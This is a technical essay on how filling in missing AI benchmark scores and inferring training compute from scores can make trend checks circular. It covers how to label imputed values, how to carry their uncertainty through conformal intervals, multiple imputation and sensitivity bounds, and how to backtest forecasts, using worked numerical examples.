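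Using later models' scores to fill a gap is reasonable for describing the past, but it invalidates a test of forecasting. Suppose models in years 0, 1 and 3 have logits of 0, 1 and 4, and the year 2 model has no score. An analyst in year 1 would draw a line through the known scores and predict 3 for year 3, an error of 1. If the analyst instead fills year 2 with 2.5, halfway between 1 and 4, a line fitted to years 0 to 2 predicts 3.67, and the error falls to 0.33. The forecast seems to improve by two-thirds, but only because the filled value was calculated from the year 3 score it is meant to predict.

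Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, call the use of data from the future "temporal leakage". It can be hard to notice in a table of benchmark scores, because most matrix completion methods fit the whole table at once. A 2026 result can change how closely two benchmarks seem to be related, which can change a filled-in score for a 2023 model.

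Estimates of latent capability have the same problem, because new results for other models can shift them, though only slightly according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. If an analyst fits a line to today's values for models released before 2025 and uses it to predict the 2025 models, the early values already contain some information from the later models. The effect may be small when the early models have many scores, but the only way to know is to refit the index with only the data available at the time, as Anthropic did for its own version.

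The rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index is evidence of progress, but the scores that the index implies for missing results add nothing to that evidence. If the capability estimates rise by a steady amount each year, the implied score on any benchmark must rise along an S-shaped curve. Plotting the implied scores for 20 benchmarks will therefore produce 20 smooth curves, all derived from the same trend.

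Converting capability to another measure can hide the same circularity. Ho and colleagues found that METR's time horizons roughly follow

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability on their original scale. Since they estimate that C rises by 0.55 units a year among leading models, the formula makes time horizons grow by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year. That is a doubling time of about four months. If someone used the formula to fill in horizons for models that METR never tested, the completed series would show exponential growth with about this doubling time. This would not be new evidence that time horizons grow exponentially, because a straight line in C always becomes an exponential curve under the formula.

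Comparing capability with horizons that METR actually measured is a better test, provided the capability estimates don't already use those horizons. The 38 benchmarks in the original analysis did not include METR's, but Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR Time Horizons among the 59 now in the index. Repeating the comparison with the current index would therefore partly compare METR's results with themselves. This probably matters little for a model with dozens of other scores, but the METR result could strongly affect the estimate for a model near the four-score minimum. An analyst can avoid the overlap by refitting the index without METR's results.

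The overlap also matters for claims that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best index score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and describes this as consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. The two results agree on direction but differ considerably in size and date. They also cover many of the same models. If developers began training more heavily on the kinds of coding and reasoning tasks that both measures include, both could accelerate without an equal acceleration in other abilities. Their agreement is therefore some evidence against a quirk in one method, but much weaker evidence against a bias in both.

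### Training compute inferred from scores

A trend against training compute can be circular even if every benchmark score is real, because some of the compute values may have been estimated from those scores. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, describes several ways to estimate it. Epoch AI prefers a published figure. Without one, it usually calculates the number of operations from the model's size and training data, or multiplies the number of chips by their speed, running time and typical utilisation.

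When those details are too scarce, it can infer compute from benchmark scores:

1. Collect models with known training compute and scores on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from compute.
3. Take a model with unknown compute and read the curves backwards, from its scores to the compute that would normally produce them.
4. Combine the result with anything known about the developer's computing resources.

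Epoch AI also checks that the estimates remain reasonable when it holds out some of the benchmark results.

Suppose an analyst then regresses scores on compute. On the logit scale, the curve for a benchmark is y = a + bx, where x is the logarithm of compute. Using the curve to estimate x from a score gives x̂ = (y − a)/b, so y = a + bx̂. The new point is exactly on the line, as it would be if the analyst had known the compute and used the line to fill in the score. By the earlier proof, adding such points to the same regression leaves the slope unchanged, raises R² and shrinks the standard error.

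Real estimates are less tidy because Epoch AI combines several benchmarks. A model that is unusually good at coding will score above the coding curve and below some others. The remaining scatter then shows how uneven the model's abilities are, but gives little evidence about how well compute predicts scores.

The way the analyst infers compute can also change the slope. If the four-model example used training compute of 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations in place of release dates, the logit would rise by 0.8 for each tenfold increase in compute. If the analyst then predicts compute from scores with an ordinary regression, instead of reading the original line backwards, the inferred points will be on a line with a slope of 0.8/0.64 = 1.25. Adding them to the data makes compute look more effective than it does in the measured data alone.

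Inferred compute causes a bigger problem for estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements that let developers get the same performance with less compute). Suppose a new model has a logit of 3.5, which corresponds to 10²⁶ operations on the original line. If the developer actually used 10²⁵ operations and a better training method, the model's logit is 0.8 higher than the trend in older models predicts for that much compute. The inferred value hides this improvement because it assigns the model ten times the compute it used.

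Epoch AI reduces the error by fitting the curves to models with similar algorithmic efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This helps account for average efficiency, but it can't identify an unusually efficient model, because that would require knowing the model's compute independently.

Inferring a model's training compute from its benchmark scores can hide real differences between models. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ operations. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 did better than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. An analyst who inferred the newer models' compute from the older models' curve would have wrongly concluded that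 they used more. Denain left out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. This avoids circularity, but the trend may not apply to those models.

The inferred values are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used S-shaped curves to extrapolate overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench across a tenfold increase in compute, with an average error of 6 percentage points. If a model's score were 6 points off the GPQA Diamond trend, inferring its compute from that trend would give an estimate wrong by a factor of about three.

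Epoch AI warns that compute estimates based on benchmark performance "should be excluded" from analyses of how benchmarks relate to compute. Analysts can filter them out using the "Training compute estimation method" field in its database. Filtering by confidence label works less well. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that a question mark on its plots indicates a "Speculative" value, which could be wrong by a factor of about 30 in either direction. Some speculative values come from benchmark scores, but others, such as the estimate for GPT-4, come from second-hand reports about hardware and training time. Removing every speculative value would therefore discard usable data, while keeping them all could leave in estimates derived from benchmark scores.

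Published estimates can depend on the choice of compute data. Ho and colleagues based their main estimate of algorithmic progress on three Llama families, comparing models of different sizes within each family. They found that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year. When they instead estimated the effect of compute from all models with compute estimates, the factor was 2.7. They expected a lower figure because a regression across all models attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute. Any compute values derived from scores would tend to lower the estimate further, because a model more efficient than the curve would be assigned more compute than it used.

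### Circular analysis in other sciences

Neuroscientists have studied a closely related error, which Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call double dipping in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. Researchers double dip when they use the same data to choose which measurements to analyse and then to test a hypothesis about them. In brain imaging, for example, a scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes called voxels. A researcher might pick the voxels that respond more to one picture than another, then use the same scans to show that the chosen region responds more to that picture.

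To measure the effect, Kriegeskorte and colleagues tried to identify from brain scans what kind of object people were looking at and which of two tasks they were doing. They chose voxels using all the scans, then split the scans into training and test sets. Their method identified both the object category and the task with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It did equally well on random numbers.

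The data had been split only after the voxels were selected, so the selection had favoured voxels that happened to show the same pattern in both halves. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the object category fell only to about 75% and remained significant. One of the two original findings was therefore entirely spurious, and the other was real but exaggerated. Similarly, a circular check can't distinguish a true AI trend from a false one, so a trend checked this way may still be true.

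Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one circular analysis, and another 14% gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think that the main claims of all these papers were wrong, since the distortion may often have been small. They call circularity "the error that beautifies results" because it tends to make findings look cleaner and easier to publish. Filled-in points on a trend line are attractive for a similar reason, since they make the plot look fuller and the line look better supported.

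Analysts of AI trends can bias their results by selecting which real measurements to keep, as well as by inventing missing ones. If they keep only the benchmarks on which progress looks smooth and then report how smooth progress is on those benchmarks, the smoothness they report comes partly from the selection, even if no scores are missing.

In their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a case in which imputation itself caused the error. They reviewed studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Several reported that complex methods were much better than logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method. They found that one of these studies had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, and two others had wrongly reused an already imputed dataset. After they corrected the errors,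 the complex methods were not substantially better than logistic regression.

Filling in the data before splitting it lets the imputation method use the test data, so the results can be too good even if the analyst does everything else correctly. The same problem arises if someone completes a table of benchmark scores, then hides some cells and tests how well a trend predicts them, because the hidden scores have already influenced the filled-in values around them. The safe order is to hide the scores first, then fill the gaps and fit the trend using only the remaining scores. Kapoor and Narayanan add that readers could not have found any of the errors in the civil-war papers from the text alone, so the code and data have to be available too.

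The published survey covers 22 reviews from 17 fields, which had found leakage affecting 294 papers. It treats this count as a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews examined only the text of the papers. The count does not estimate how often leakage occurs, since the survey looked for reviews that had already found errors.

A subtler kind of circularity is presenting an established fact as a new discovery. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that this has affected more than three thousand studies of brain networks over a decade. Rubinov recommends building established facts into a comparison model, then testing whether a proposed discovery explains anything the model does not.

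The same test would be useful for comparisons between measures of AI capability, since a long time span inflates their correlations as it does for individual benchmarks. Suppose release date contributes a variance of 4 to each of two measures, and unrelated noise adds 0.5 to each. Their correlation is 4/4.5 = 0.89, which gives an R² of 0.79, even though the measures are uncorrelated among models released in the same month. Hiding some of the models doesn't help, because the measures are also correlated through release date among the hidden models.

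The R² of 0.85 that Ho and colleagues found between capability and time horizons may therefore be high largely because both rise over time. A stricter check would remove the date trend from each measure and test whether models ahead of the trend on one are also ahead on the other.

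## Marking estimated scores and carrying their uncertainty into the trend

People often reuse a table of AI benchmark scores for purposes its makers didn't plan. When missing scores have been filled in, these users can avoid circular checks only if the table shows which scores are estimates and what went into them. Even with correct labels, a trend fitted to estimates as if they were exact will look too precise, so the trend's uncertainty has to include theirs.

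### What a record needs

The table below shows a real record of an observed score and an invented record of an imputed one. The real record is adapted from an example in the BenchPress data, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos released with their paper.

| Field | Observed score | Imputed score |
|---|---|---|
| Model and benchmark | GPT-5.2 on AIME 2025 | Model X on benchmark Y |
| Score | 100% | 83% |
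| Status | Observed | Imputed |
| Source | OpenAI's release post, with its address | Calculated, no test run |
| Test settings | Thinking mode, extra-high effort, no tools, one attempt per question | Predicts a run without tools, one attempt per question |
| Method and version | – | Two-factor matrix completion, version 1.2 |
| Inputs | – | Score table of 1 May 2026, including 22 scores for X; no release dates or compute |
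| Date | Not given | 3 May 2026 |
| 90% interval | Not given | 70% to 97% |
| Rejected values | 99%, from the model card | – |

The dataset needs a separate field that marks each score as measured or imputed, because a footnote or a hollow dot on a chart is lost when someone exports the numbers. With that field, anyone can refit the trend without the imputed scores.

Test settings matter because the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs can differ by 1 to 3 points even with identical prompts, and that changing the testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points. For an imputed score, the settings describe the run it is meant to predict.

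Listing the inputs to an imputed score, and their date, lets a reader check whether the estimate used release dates or, for an older model, results that came out later. Using either would make some checks of a trend circular.

Observed scores need intervals too. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so if a model has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly, its score on a single run has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or 7.3 points. Rejected values are also worth keeping, especially near the ends of the scale. If the analyst moves a score of 100% to 99.9%, its logit becomes 6.9, compared with 4.6 for a score of 99%.

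### How existing collections mark their data

BenchPress records the source address of every observed score and whether the test settings match its standard ones. When sources disagree, it ranks the developer's release post first and outside leaderboards last. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that developers' figures may be too optimistic, but their August 2026 update keeps 2,756 alternative values alongside the 8,713 main ones, so an analyst can reverse the ranking and see whether the trend changes.

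Batzner and colleagues' format for Every Eval Ever separates scores copied from papers and leaderboards ("documentation") from the results of evaluation runs. It also has fields for who ran the test, the test settings, and standard errors or confidence intervals. Each record must include the date it was created, but the test date is optional. Nobody can edit an accepted record, so contributors have to file a correction or retraction, which keeps older analyses reproducible.

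The format's top-level fields do not distinguish measurements from estimates, because each record is meant to describe an evaluation run. If a contributor copied an estimate from a leaderboard, it would count as "documentation", just like a measured score copied from a paper. Contributors cannot add top-level fields, but they could put a flag among the additional details. *Evaluation Cards* also lists an optional stable identifier for each result. A record of an imputed score could use these identifiers to list the observed scores it was estimated from.

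Records in a good format can still be incomplete. For about 99% of the runs in Every Eval Ever, the service that ran the model is unreported or unknown. The collection's list of its most-tested models also has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 610 and 604 runs. Unless an analyst merges such entries, a completion method will treat them as two similar models with many gaps and may fill gaps in one using scores from the other.

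Epoch AI's database of training compute has separate fields for confidence and estimation method, and only the method field shows whether a value came from benchmark scores. The confidence label still helps judge how much a value could distort a fit. If scores rise by 0.8 logits for each tenfold increase in compute, the 30-fold error possible in a "Speculative" value can put a model 1.2 logits off the line.

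Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, marks some of the scores on its overall index "Estimate (independent evaluation forthcoming)". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), included these estimates when measuring how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. It warned that the company's data feed did not clearly label the estimates, that they were most common for older models, and that it was unclear how the company produced them.

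The median rate in MIRI's summary was a 16-fold fall per year. When a commenter objected to the unlabelled estimates, the author replied that using only models from July 2024 onwards gave a median of 1.22 powers of ten, or about 17-fold. This is reassuring about the median, but restricting the models changes the period as well as the share of scores that are estimated. With a flag on each estimated score, the author could have removed the estimates without changing the period.

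The label marking a score as an estimate can get lost each time someone copies the data. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* copies the totals for a gallery of models directly from Artificial Analysis. If one of those totals is an estimate, readers can tell only if the label was copied too.

Estimated index scores also need the index's version number. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0 of the index, from October 2026, dropped four evaluations and added three, so an estimate of a model's score on the previous version doesn't apply to the new one. Even a measured index score can contain assigned values, because AutomationBench-AA, one of the nine evaluations in the index, counts a task that ends in an error as zero.

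In July 2026, BenchLM, a website that ranks models, replaced its conservative fill for missing results with wider intervals and the labels "Supported" and "Estimated". A conservative fill lowers a model's score because nobody has tested it, which makes missing evidence look like weakness. A wider interval shows the lack of evidence without moving the estimate. Only a comparison with real results can show how much wider the interval should be.

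### Prediction intervals for single scores

BenchPress calculates its intervals from its errors on scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid from it:

1. Hide some observed scores, predict them, and record the absolute errors.
2. Train a small neural network to predict the size of each error. Its inputs include how much different prediction methods disagree and how many scores the model and benchmark have. Call the predicted size r.
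3. Divide each actual error by its r and find the value q that 90% of these ratios do not exceed.
4. For a new prediction ŝ, report the interval from ŝ − qr to ŝ + qr.

If q is 2.7 and r is 5 points, the interval extends 13.5 points either side of the prediction, so the prediction of 83% in the sample record has an interval of 70% to 97%.

The 90% intervals in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's tests were about 27 points wide. The median error was only 4.6 points, but half of the errors were larger than that. If the errors followed a bell curve, a median of 4.6 would correspond to a 90% interval about 22 points wide. The extra width suggests that large errors are more common than in a bell curve.

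This method is called conformal prediction. Its guarantee requires the new cell to be exchangeable with the hidden ones, meaning that its ratio of error to r is equally likely to have any rank among all the ratios. With 99 hidden cells and one new cell, the new ratio then has a 10% chance of being among the ten largest of the 100. The interval therefore contains the true score 90% of the time, even if scores are not low-rank and the error predictions are poor, though poor predictions make the intervals wider than necessary.

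Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress's 80% intervals on 23 benchmarks that each had at least 30 scores. They hid ten scores per benchmark and gave BenchPress 5, 10, 15 or 20 of the others. The intervals contained between 79.8% and 80.0% of the hidden scores each time, and their median width fell from 32 points with 5 scores to 23 points with 20.

These results apply to published scores on popular benchmarks. If developers withhold weak results, the empty cells aren't exchangeable with the published ones, and the intervals could miss the true scores far more often. A new generation of models can also break exchangeability. Even when exchangeability holds, the coverage guarantee is an average over all cells. Intervals with 90% coverage overall could contain 95% of the true scores for well-tested models and 70% for obscure ones.

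Using the error predictions to keep only the most reliable fills should reduce error, but it could also change the trend. The median error was 1.83 points among the 20% of cells that BenchPress rated safest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that reasoning models and high-scoring models are easier to predict, so this filter would tend to remove older and weaker models.

Intervals for single scores don't determine the uncertainty of an average, because the errors may be correlated. If an analyst averages 25 imputed scores for one model and their errors are independent, the error of the average is typically a fifth as large as that of a single score. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the error of the average is still 72% as large. To carry the uncertainty into a trend, the analyst has to vary all the imputed scores in the table together.

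### Multiple imputation

In multiple imputation, the analyst creates several completed tables and fits the trend to each. To make each table, the analyst first draws a plausible version of the imputation model, for example by refitting it to a random resample of the observed data. The analyst then fills each gap with that version's prediction plus random noise about as large as the model's typical error.

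Rubin's rule, named after the statistician Donald Rubin, combines the results from m tables. The pooled slope is the average of the m slopes, and its variance is

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

Here W is the average of the squared standard errors from the tables, and B is the variance of the slopes across tables. W measures the uncertainty that would remain if no scores were missing. B measures the uncertainty about the missing scores, and the extra B/m accounts for having only m tables.

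Suppose five completed tables give slopes of 0.50, 0.56, 0.44, 0.60 and 0.40 logits a year, each with a standard error of 0.05:

- The pooled slope is 0.50.
- W = 0.05² = 0.0025.
- B = (0² + 0.06² + 0.06² + 0.10² + 0.10²)/4 = 0.0068.
- T = 0.0025 + 1.2 × 0.0068 = 0.01066.

The pooled standard error is √0.01066, or about 0.10, twice the value from any one table. After Rubin's adjustment for the small number of tables, the 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 0.75. An analyst who had only the first table would have reported roughly 0.40 to 0.60.

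Making thousands of tables would only reduce the standard error to about 0.096. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining variance would come from uncertainty about the missing scores, and reducing it would require more test results or better predictors.

It is essential to draw a new version of the imputation model for each table, because reusing one version understates the error in the trend. In the earlier example, four early models took two benchmarks, four later ones took only the second, and the analyst filled the later models' gaps by subtracting the one-logit difference between the benchmarks. If that difference is uncertain by 0.5 logits, all four filled scores move up or down together, which adds an error of about 0.10 to the slope. If the analyst keeps the difference fixed and gives each filled score its own noise of 0.5 logits, the errors partly cancel and add only 0.05.

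BenchPress averages ten completed tables, all fitted to the same observed scores and differing only in their random starting values. The spread among the tables measures how much the result depends on those starting values. It could be close to zero even if the missing scores were very uncertain, so the tables are not multiple imputations.

The usual advice is to include every variable from the later analysis in the imputation model, which for a trend over time includes release dates. If the imputation model leaves out dates, it will give an AI model with no informative scores a value near the benchmark's average, whether that AI model came out in 2023 or 2026, and the trend will be too flat. With dates included, the imputed scores scatter around the trend, and Rubin's rule adds enough uncertainty that an AI model with no informative scores has almost no influence on the estimate. Scores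 imputed using dates are therefore acceptable for estimating a slope, but comparing them with the trend doesn't test the trend.

Rubin's rule can't detect an error that all the tables share. Suppose the developers of recent models have withheld weak results, and the imputation model was fitted only to published ones. If this raises every slope by 0.3, the true slope in the example is 0.20, which is outside the reported interval. The slopes vary no more between tables than before, so the pooled standard error is still 0.10.

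### Fitting everything at once

A Bayesian analysis can account for the missing scores without making completed tables. Let θ be the trend, O the observed data and U the missing scores. The estimate of the trend given the observed data is then

P(θ | O) = ∫ P(θ | O, U) P(U | O) dU

The formula averages the answer over every possible set of missing scores, giving more weight to plausible sets. Multiple imputation approximates this average with a few randomly filled-in tables. A joint fit under the same assumptions gives the same answer directly from the observed scores.

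The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a fit of this kind to estimate capability and leaves the trend for a later step. Epoch AI normally runs the calculation four times from different starting points and keeps 1,000 draws from each run. Each of the 4,000 draws is a complete set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. An analyst with access to the draws could treat each one as a completed table, fit a trend line to it, and combine the results by Rubin's rule.

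This is better than treating the models' published credible intervals as separate error bars. In a draw where the newer benchmarks are harder, all the models that depend on them are more capable, so their errors are correlated. Separate error bars ignore this correlation and can make the slope look too certain. The draws still don't capture every kind of uncertainty. Because the index fixes the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, a slope measured in index points can't reflect uncertainty about the distance between those two models.

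Epoch AI also checks that the four runs agree and that the draws for every parameter are equivalent to at least 400 independent ones. If a fit fails these checks, Epoch AI takes more draws, up to 16,000 per run. The checks catch errors in the calculation but not in the assumptions. Like the usual form of multiple imputation, the fit assumes that, given the observed data, the chance that a score is missing doesn't depend on its value.

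### When the missing scores may be worse than predicted

If scores may be missing not at random, the analyst can test how much this would affect the conclusion. The simplest way is to lower every imputed score by a fixed amount, refit the trend, and repeat with larger amounts until the conclusion changes. Lowering the scores on the logit scale is usually better, because no reduction there can push a score below zero.

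In the example with two benchmarks, the early models had observed logits of 0, 2, 1 and 3, and the four later models had imputed logits of 3. Lowering the imputed values has this effect:

| Reduction in logits | Later models' score | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.38 | 0.10 to 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.29 | −0.01 to 0.58 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.19 | −0.12 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.00 | −0.36 to 0.36 |

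The upward trend stops being statistically significant when the imputed scores are lowered by about 0.5 logits. That is only three percentage points, and a developer could easily withhold a result that far below expectations. If it had taken 2 logits, the missing scores would have to be more than 20 points worse than predicted, which is much less plausible. The table treats the imputed scores as exact to keep the arithmetic simple. A full analysis would repeat the multiple imputation for every row, and the wider intervals would include zero at a smaller reduction.

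Lowering all the imputed scores by the same amount moves the trend line down but hardly changes its slope if early and late models have similar gaps. If most of the gaps are in the early years, it makes the trend steeper. An equal reduction can therefore miss the effect of developers becoming more selective, and an analyst who suspects this should try a reduction that grows with release date.

How far to lower an estimated score depends on why the result is missing. A developer may have withheld a poor result on a difficult new test, but if a strong model has no score on an old, easy test, probably nobody thought it worth running. Lowering the second estimate as much as the first would make the analysis needlessly pessimistic.

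An analyst who doesn't want to assume anything about the missing scores can calculate bounds on the trend. To get the highest possible slope, the analyst sets every missing score from before the average release date to 0% and every one after it to 100%. Swapping these values gives the lowest possible slope. This calculation has to use raw percentages, not logits.

In the same example, the early models' scores are 50%, 88%, 73% and 95%. If the four later scores could be anything from 0% to 100%, the slope could be anything from a fall of 13 points a year to a rise of 6. Real tables have even more gaps. In BenchPress's filtered table, 23.3% of the cells are full, so if every benchmark used percentages, the bounds on the average score would be almost 77 points apart.

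Extra assumptions narrow the bounds. If every later model scores at least 50%, the score of the weakest early model, the slope is between a fall of 3.6 points a year and a rise of 5.9. If every later model scores at least as high as the best early one, the slope is a rise of between 5.0 and 5.9 points a year. This second range isn't independent evidence of progress, because the analyst assumed progress to get it.

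## Testing extrapolated forecasts against models released later

Intervals and bounds describe how uncertain a trend is, but only new benchmark results can show whether it continues. The strongest test is to forecast the scores of AI models that haven't been released yet, because those scores cannot have influenced the fit. Most published tests are weaker. Several exclude the largest existing models from the fit instead of the latest ones, which shows whether a trend extends to more training compute but not to later years.

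### How to set up the test

A sound test has five steps:

1. Save a dated copy of the scores and the code, and publish it.
2. Fit every part of the method on the earlier models only, including any imputation.
3. State the forecast, with an interval, the benchmark version, the test settings, the date and the models that will count.
4. When the date arrives, compare the forecast with observed scores only.
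5. Work out how well a naive forecast would have done on the same scores.

In a backtest, the analyst has to reconstruct what people knew at a past date, and so needs the date of every score as well as the release date of every model. If somebody tested a 2023 model in 2026, a forecaster in 2024 could not have used the result. Every Eval Ever makes the test date optional, so an analyst who sorts its records by model release date may include later results in the fit.

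The second step also covers choices that people rarely think of as fitting, such as the number of factors, the shape of the curve and the list of benchmarks. If an analyst tries ten curves on the held-out years and reports the best one, the analyst has used the held-out data to choose the curve. Publishing the forecast before the later models are released prevents this.

The interval should describe where a new model's score will fall. This prediction interval is wider than the interval for the trend line, because individual models scatter around the line. For a straight line fitted to n points, it extends this far on either side of the forecast:

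k · s · √[1 + 1/n + (t\* − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²]

Here s is the typical distance of a model from the line, t\* is the forecast date, t̄ is the average date in the data, and k depends on the confidence level and n. In the earlier example with four observed scores, the line predicted 5.9 logits in year 7, or 99.7%. With s = 0.95 and k = 4.3, the 95% interval runs from −5.1 to 16.9 logits, or 0.6% to almost 100%. The assumed real score of 95% is well inside this interval, but so is nearly every other possible score. Therefore, a fair comparison of forecasts has to penalise wide intervals as well as misses.

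Scoring a forecast only against observed results keeps filled-in values from being counted as evidence for the trend that produced them, but selective reporting can still bias the test. If developers publish only their good results, a forecast that was right about all models will look too low. The forecaster can avoid this by specifying in advance which models will count, such as every general-purpose model that five named developers release in the next six months, and arranging for someone independent to test them all.

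Comparing a forecast's error with that of a naive baseline shows how hard the forecast was. Suppose the best score is 90% today, an analyst forecasts 92% for next year, and the result is 95%. The forecast's error of 3 points is less impressive given that predicting no change would have been off by only 5. One common measure is skill, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the baseline's, or 0.4 in this case. A skill of zero means that the forecast was no more accurate than the baseline.

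The number of models in the test can also be misleading. Thirty models from the same half-year provide much less evidence than thirty independent tests would. They share many training advances, so if one beats the forecast, the others probably will too.

### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, followed most of these steps. They wanted to predict how models would do on complicated tasks from their scores on standard benchmarks. They collected 77 base models (models without further training to follow instructions) from 21 families, with scores on eight benchmarks. The method has two parts:

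1. Principal component analysis reduces each model's benchmark scores to three numbers, S. These explain about 97% of the variance.
2. An S-shaped curve, accuracy = σ(β·S + α), relates the three numbers to accuracy on the new task.

Within a family such as Llama 2, S rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into S, so models from different families can have quite different abilities even with the same compute. Using S instead of compute accounts for these differences.

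Less than 1% of the scores were missing, partly because Ruan and colleagues ran many of the missing tests themselves. They filled the remaining gaps by iterative PCA with one factor. They fitted both the imputation and the three components on the training models alone, then applied them unchanged to the test models. This order is correct, but with so few gaps the imputation can't have mattered much. We can therefore learn little from the results about tables that are mostly empty.

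The training set had 47 models that used no more compute than Llama-2-7B, about 8.4 × 10²² operations. The test set had the 30 models above that limit. The split is by scale, not release date, so the test set includes BLOOM, a large model from 2022, while the training set includes the much smaller Qwen1.5-4B, from 2024.

Ruan and colleagues also excluded GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when predicting arithmetic and when predicting how different prompting methods would change GSM8K scores. Including it would have made these tests trivial. For example, a model's GSM8K score is nearly enough to tell whether it can multiply two-digit numbers. For arithmetic, they also cut the compute limit to a quarter, because otherwise too many of the models used to fit the forecast were already close to perfect.

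On four tasks that earlier researchers had called unpredictable from small models, the three components predicted the stronger models' results with lower squared error than training compute or model size did. Ruan and colleagues also tested other cutoffs, varying the share of hidden models from 60% down to 5%, and the components had much lower overall error in 7 of 8 comparisons on tasks of this kind.

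There is less evidence about agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on each of two agent benchmarks. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on the first benchmark and only GPT-4 on the second. The predictions were accurate, but one or two models are too few to show how large the errors usually are. When they held out a fifth of the models on the first benchmark, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

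Ruan and colleagues compared predictions with one to four components and chose three partly because three predicted the hidden models best. This means the testing was not fully separate from the fitting, though the effect is probably small, since two components often did nearly as well.

The forecasts they registered in advance don't have this problem. In May 2024 they published the fitted formulas and promised to check them on new models after four months. This one predicts the GSM8K score of a model that writes out its reasoning before answering:

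logit = 5.03·MMLU + 2.04·ARC-C − 0.10·HellaSwag + 0.96·Winogrande + 1.75·TruthfulQA − 2.39·XWinograd + 2.58·HumanEval − 4.77

The names stand for the model's scores, as fractions, on seven other benchmarks. Llama-2-70B's scores, which include 70% on MMLU and 30% on the coding test HumanEval, give a logit of 0.42, which corresponds to a predicted GSM8K score of 60%.

By September 2024, Ruan and colleagues had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than anything in the training set. The registered formulas predicted the new models' results reasonably well, and better than formulas based on compute did. Their predictions were least accurate for GSM8K without written-out reasoning, where Ruan and colleagues call them "a bit off".

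These forecasts need the new model's own scores on other benchmarks, so nobody could have used the formula above in May 2024 to predict how well September's best model would do. In the test, the relations between benchmarks held for models released up to four months later. This is evidence that gap-filling can work on new models, but not that anyone can predict the pace of progress.

A second version of each formula uses compute and can predict a model that does not exist yet. For the same task it is

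logit = 2.04·log₁₀C − 5.53

where C is training compute in units of 10²¹ operations for a model built like Llama 2. Llama-2-70B used 840 units, which gives 61%. Ten times as much compute would give 92%. But this forecast assumes that the developer keeps using the Llama 2 recipe, and a more efficient recipe would reach 92% with less.

### Larger models and new families

David Owen also extrapolated from small models to large ones, in backtests that Epoch AI summarised in 2023. He used 36 model sizes from 11 designs, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. He used a known scaling law to estimate each model's training loss (its average error in predicting text) from its size and training data. He then hid the strongest models' benchmark scores, fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to score for the remaining models, and used it to predict the hidden scores.

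The average error of 6 points mentioned earlier applies to overall scores forecast across a tenfold increase in compute, and errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, more than half of the predictions were within 10%, but a minority were far off, often on multiple-choice tasks. The task predictions still beat a baseline that predicts each task's average score.

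Owen's method can predict further progress on a benchmark only after models have made some. If every model so far scores no better than guessing, the data don't show when scores will start to rise steeply. This seriously limits the method on new benchmarks, which designers often make so hard that current models score close to zero.

Owen also forecast when models would pass human-level performance on BIG-Bench, which he set at 80%. He expected this at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute, with about a 90% chance by 5 × 10²⁶. This compute is an adjusted figure that depends on a model's size and the amount of its training data. Leading developers rarely disclose either, so the forecast is hard to check. Estimating the compute from benchmark scores would make the check circular.

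Owen's curve is the same for every family. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, gave each family its own starting level but assumed that all families improve with scale in the same way. For each of a few latent skills, such as reasoning, their formula is

skill = a + b₁·log s + b₂·log t + b₃·(log s)(log t)

where s is the number of parameters, t is the amount of training text, and a is the family's efficiency at that skill. One small model is enough to estimate a for a new family.

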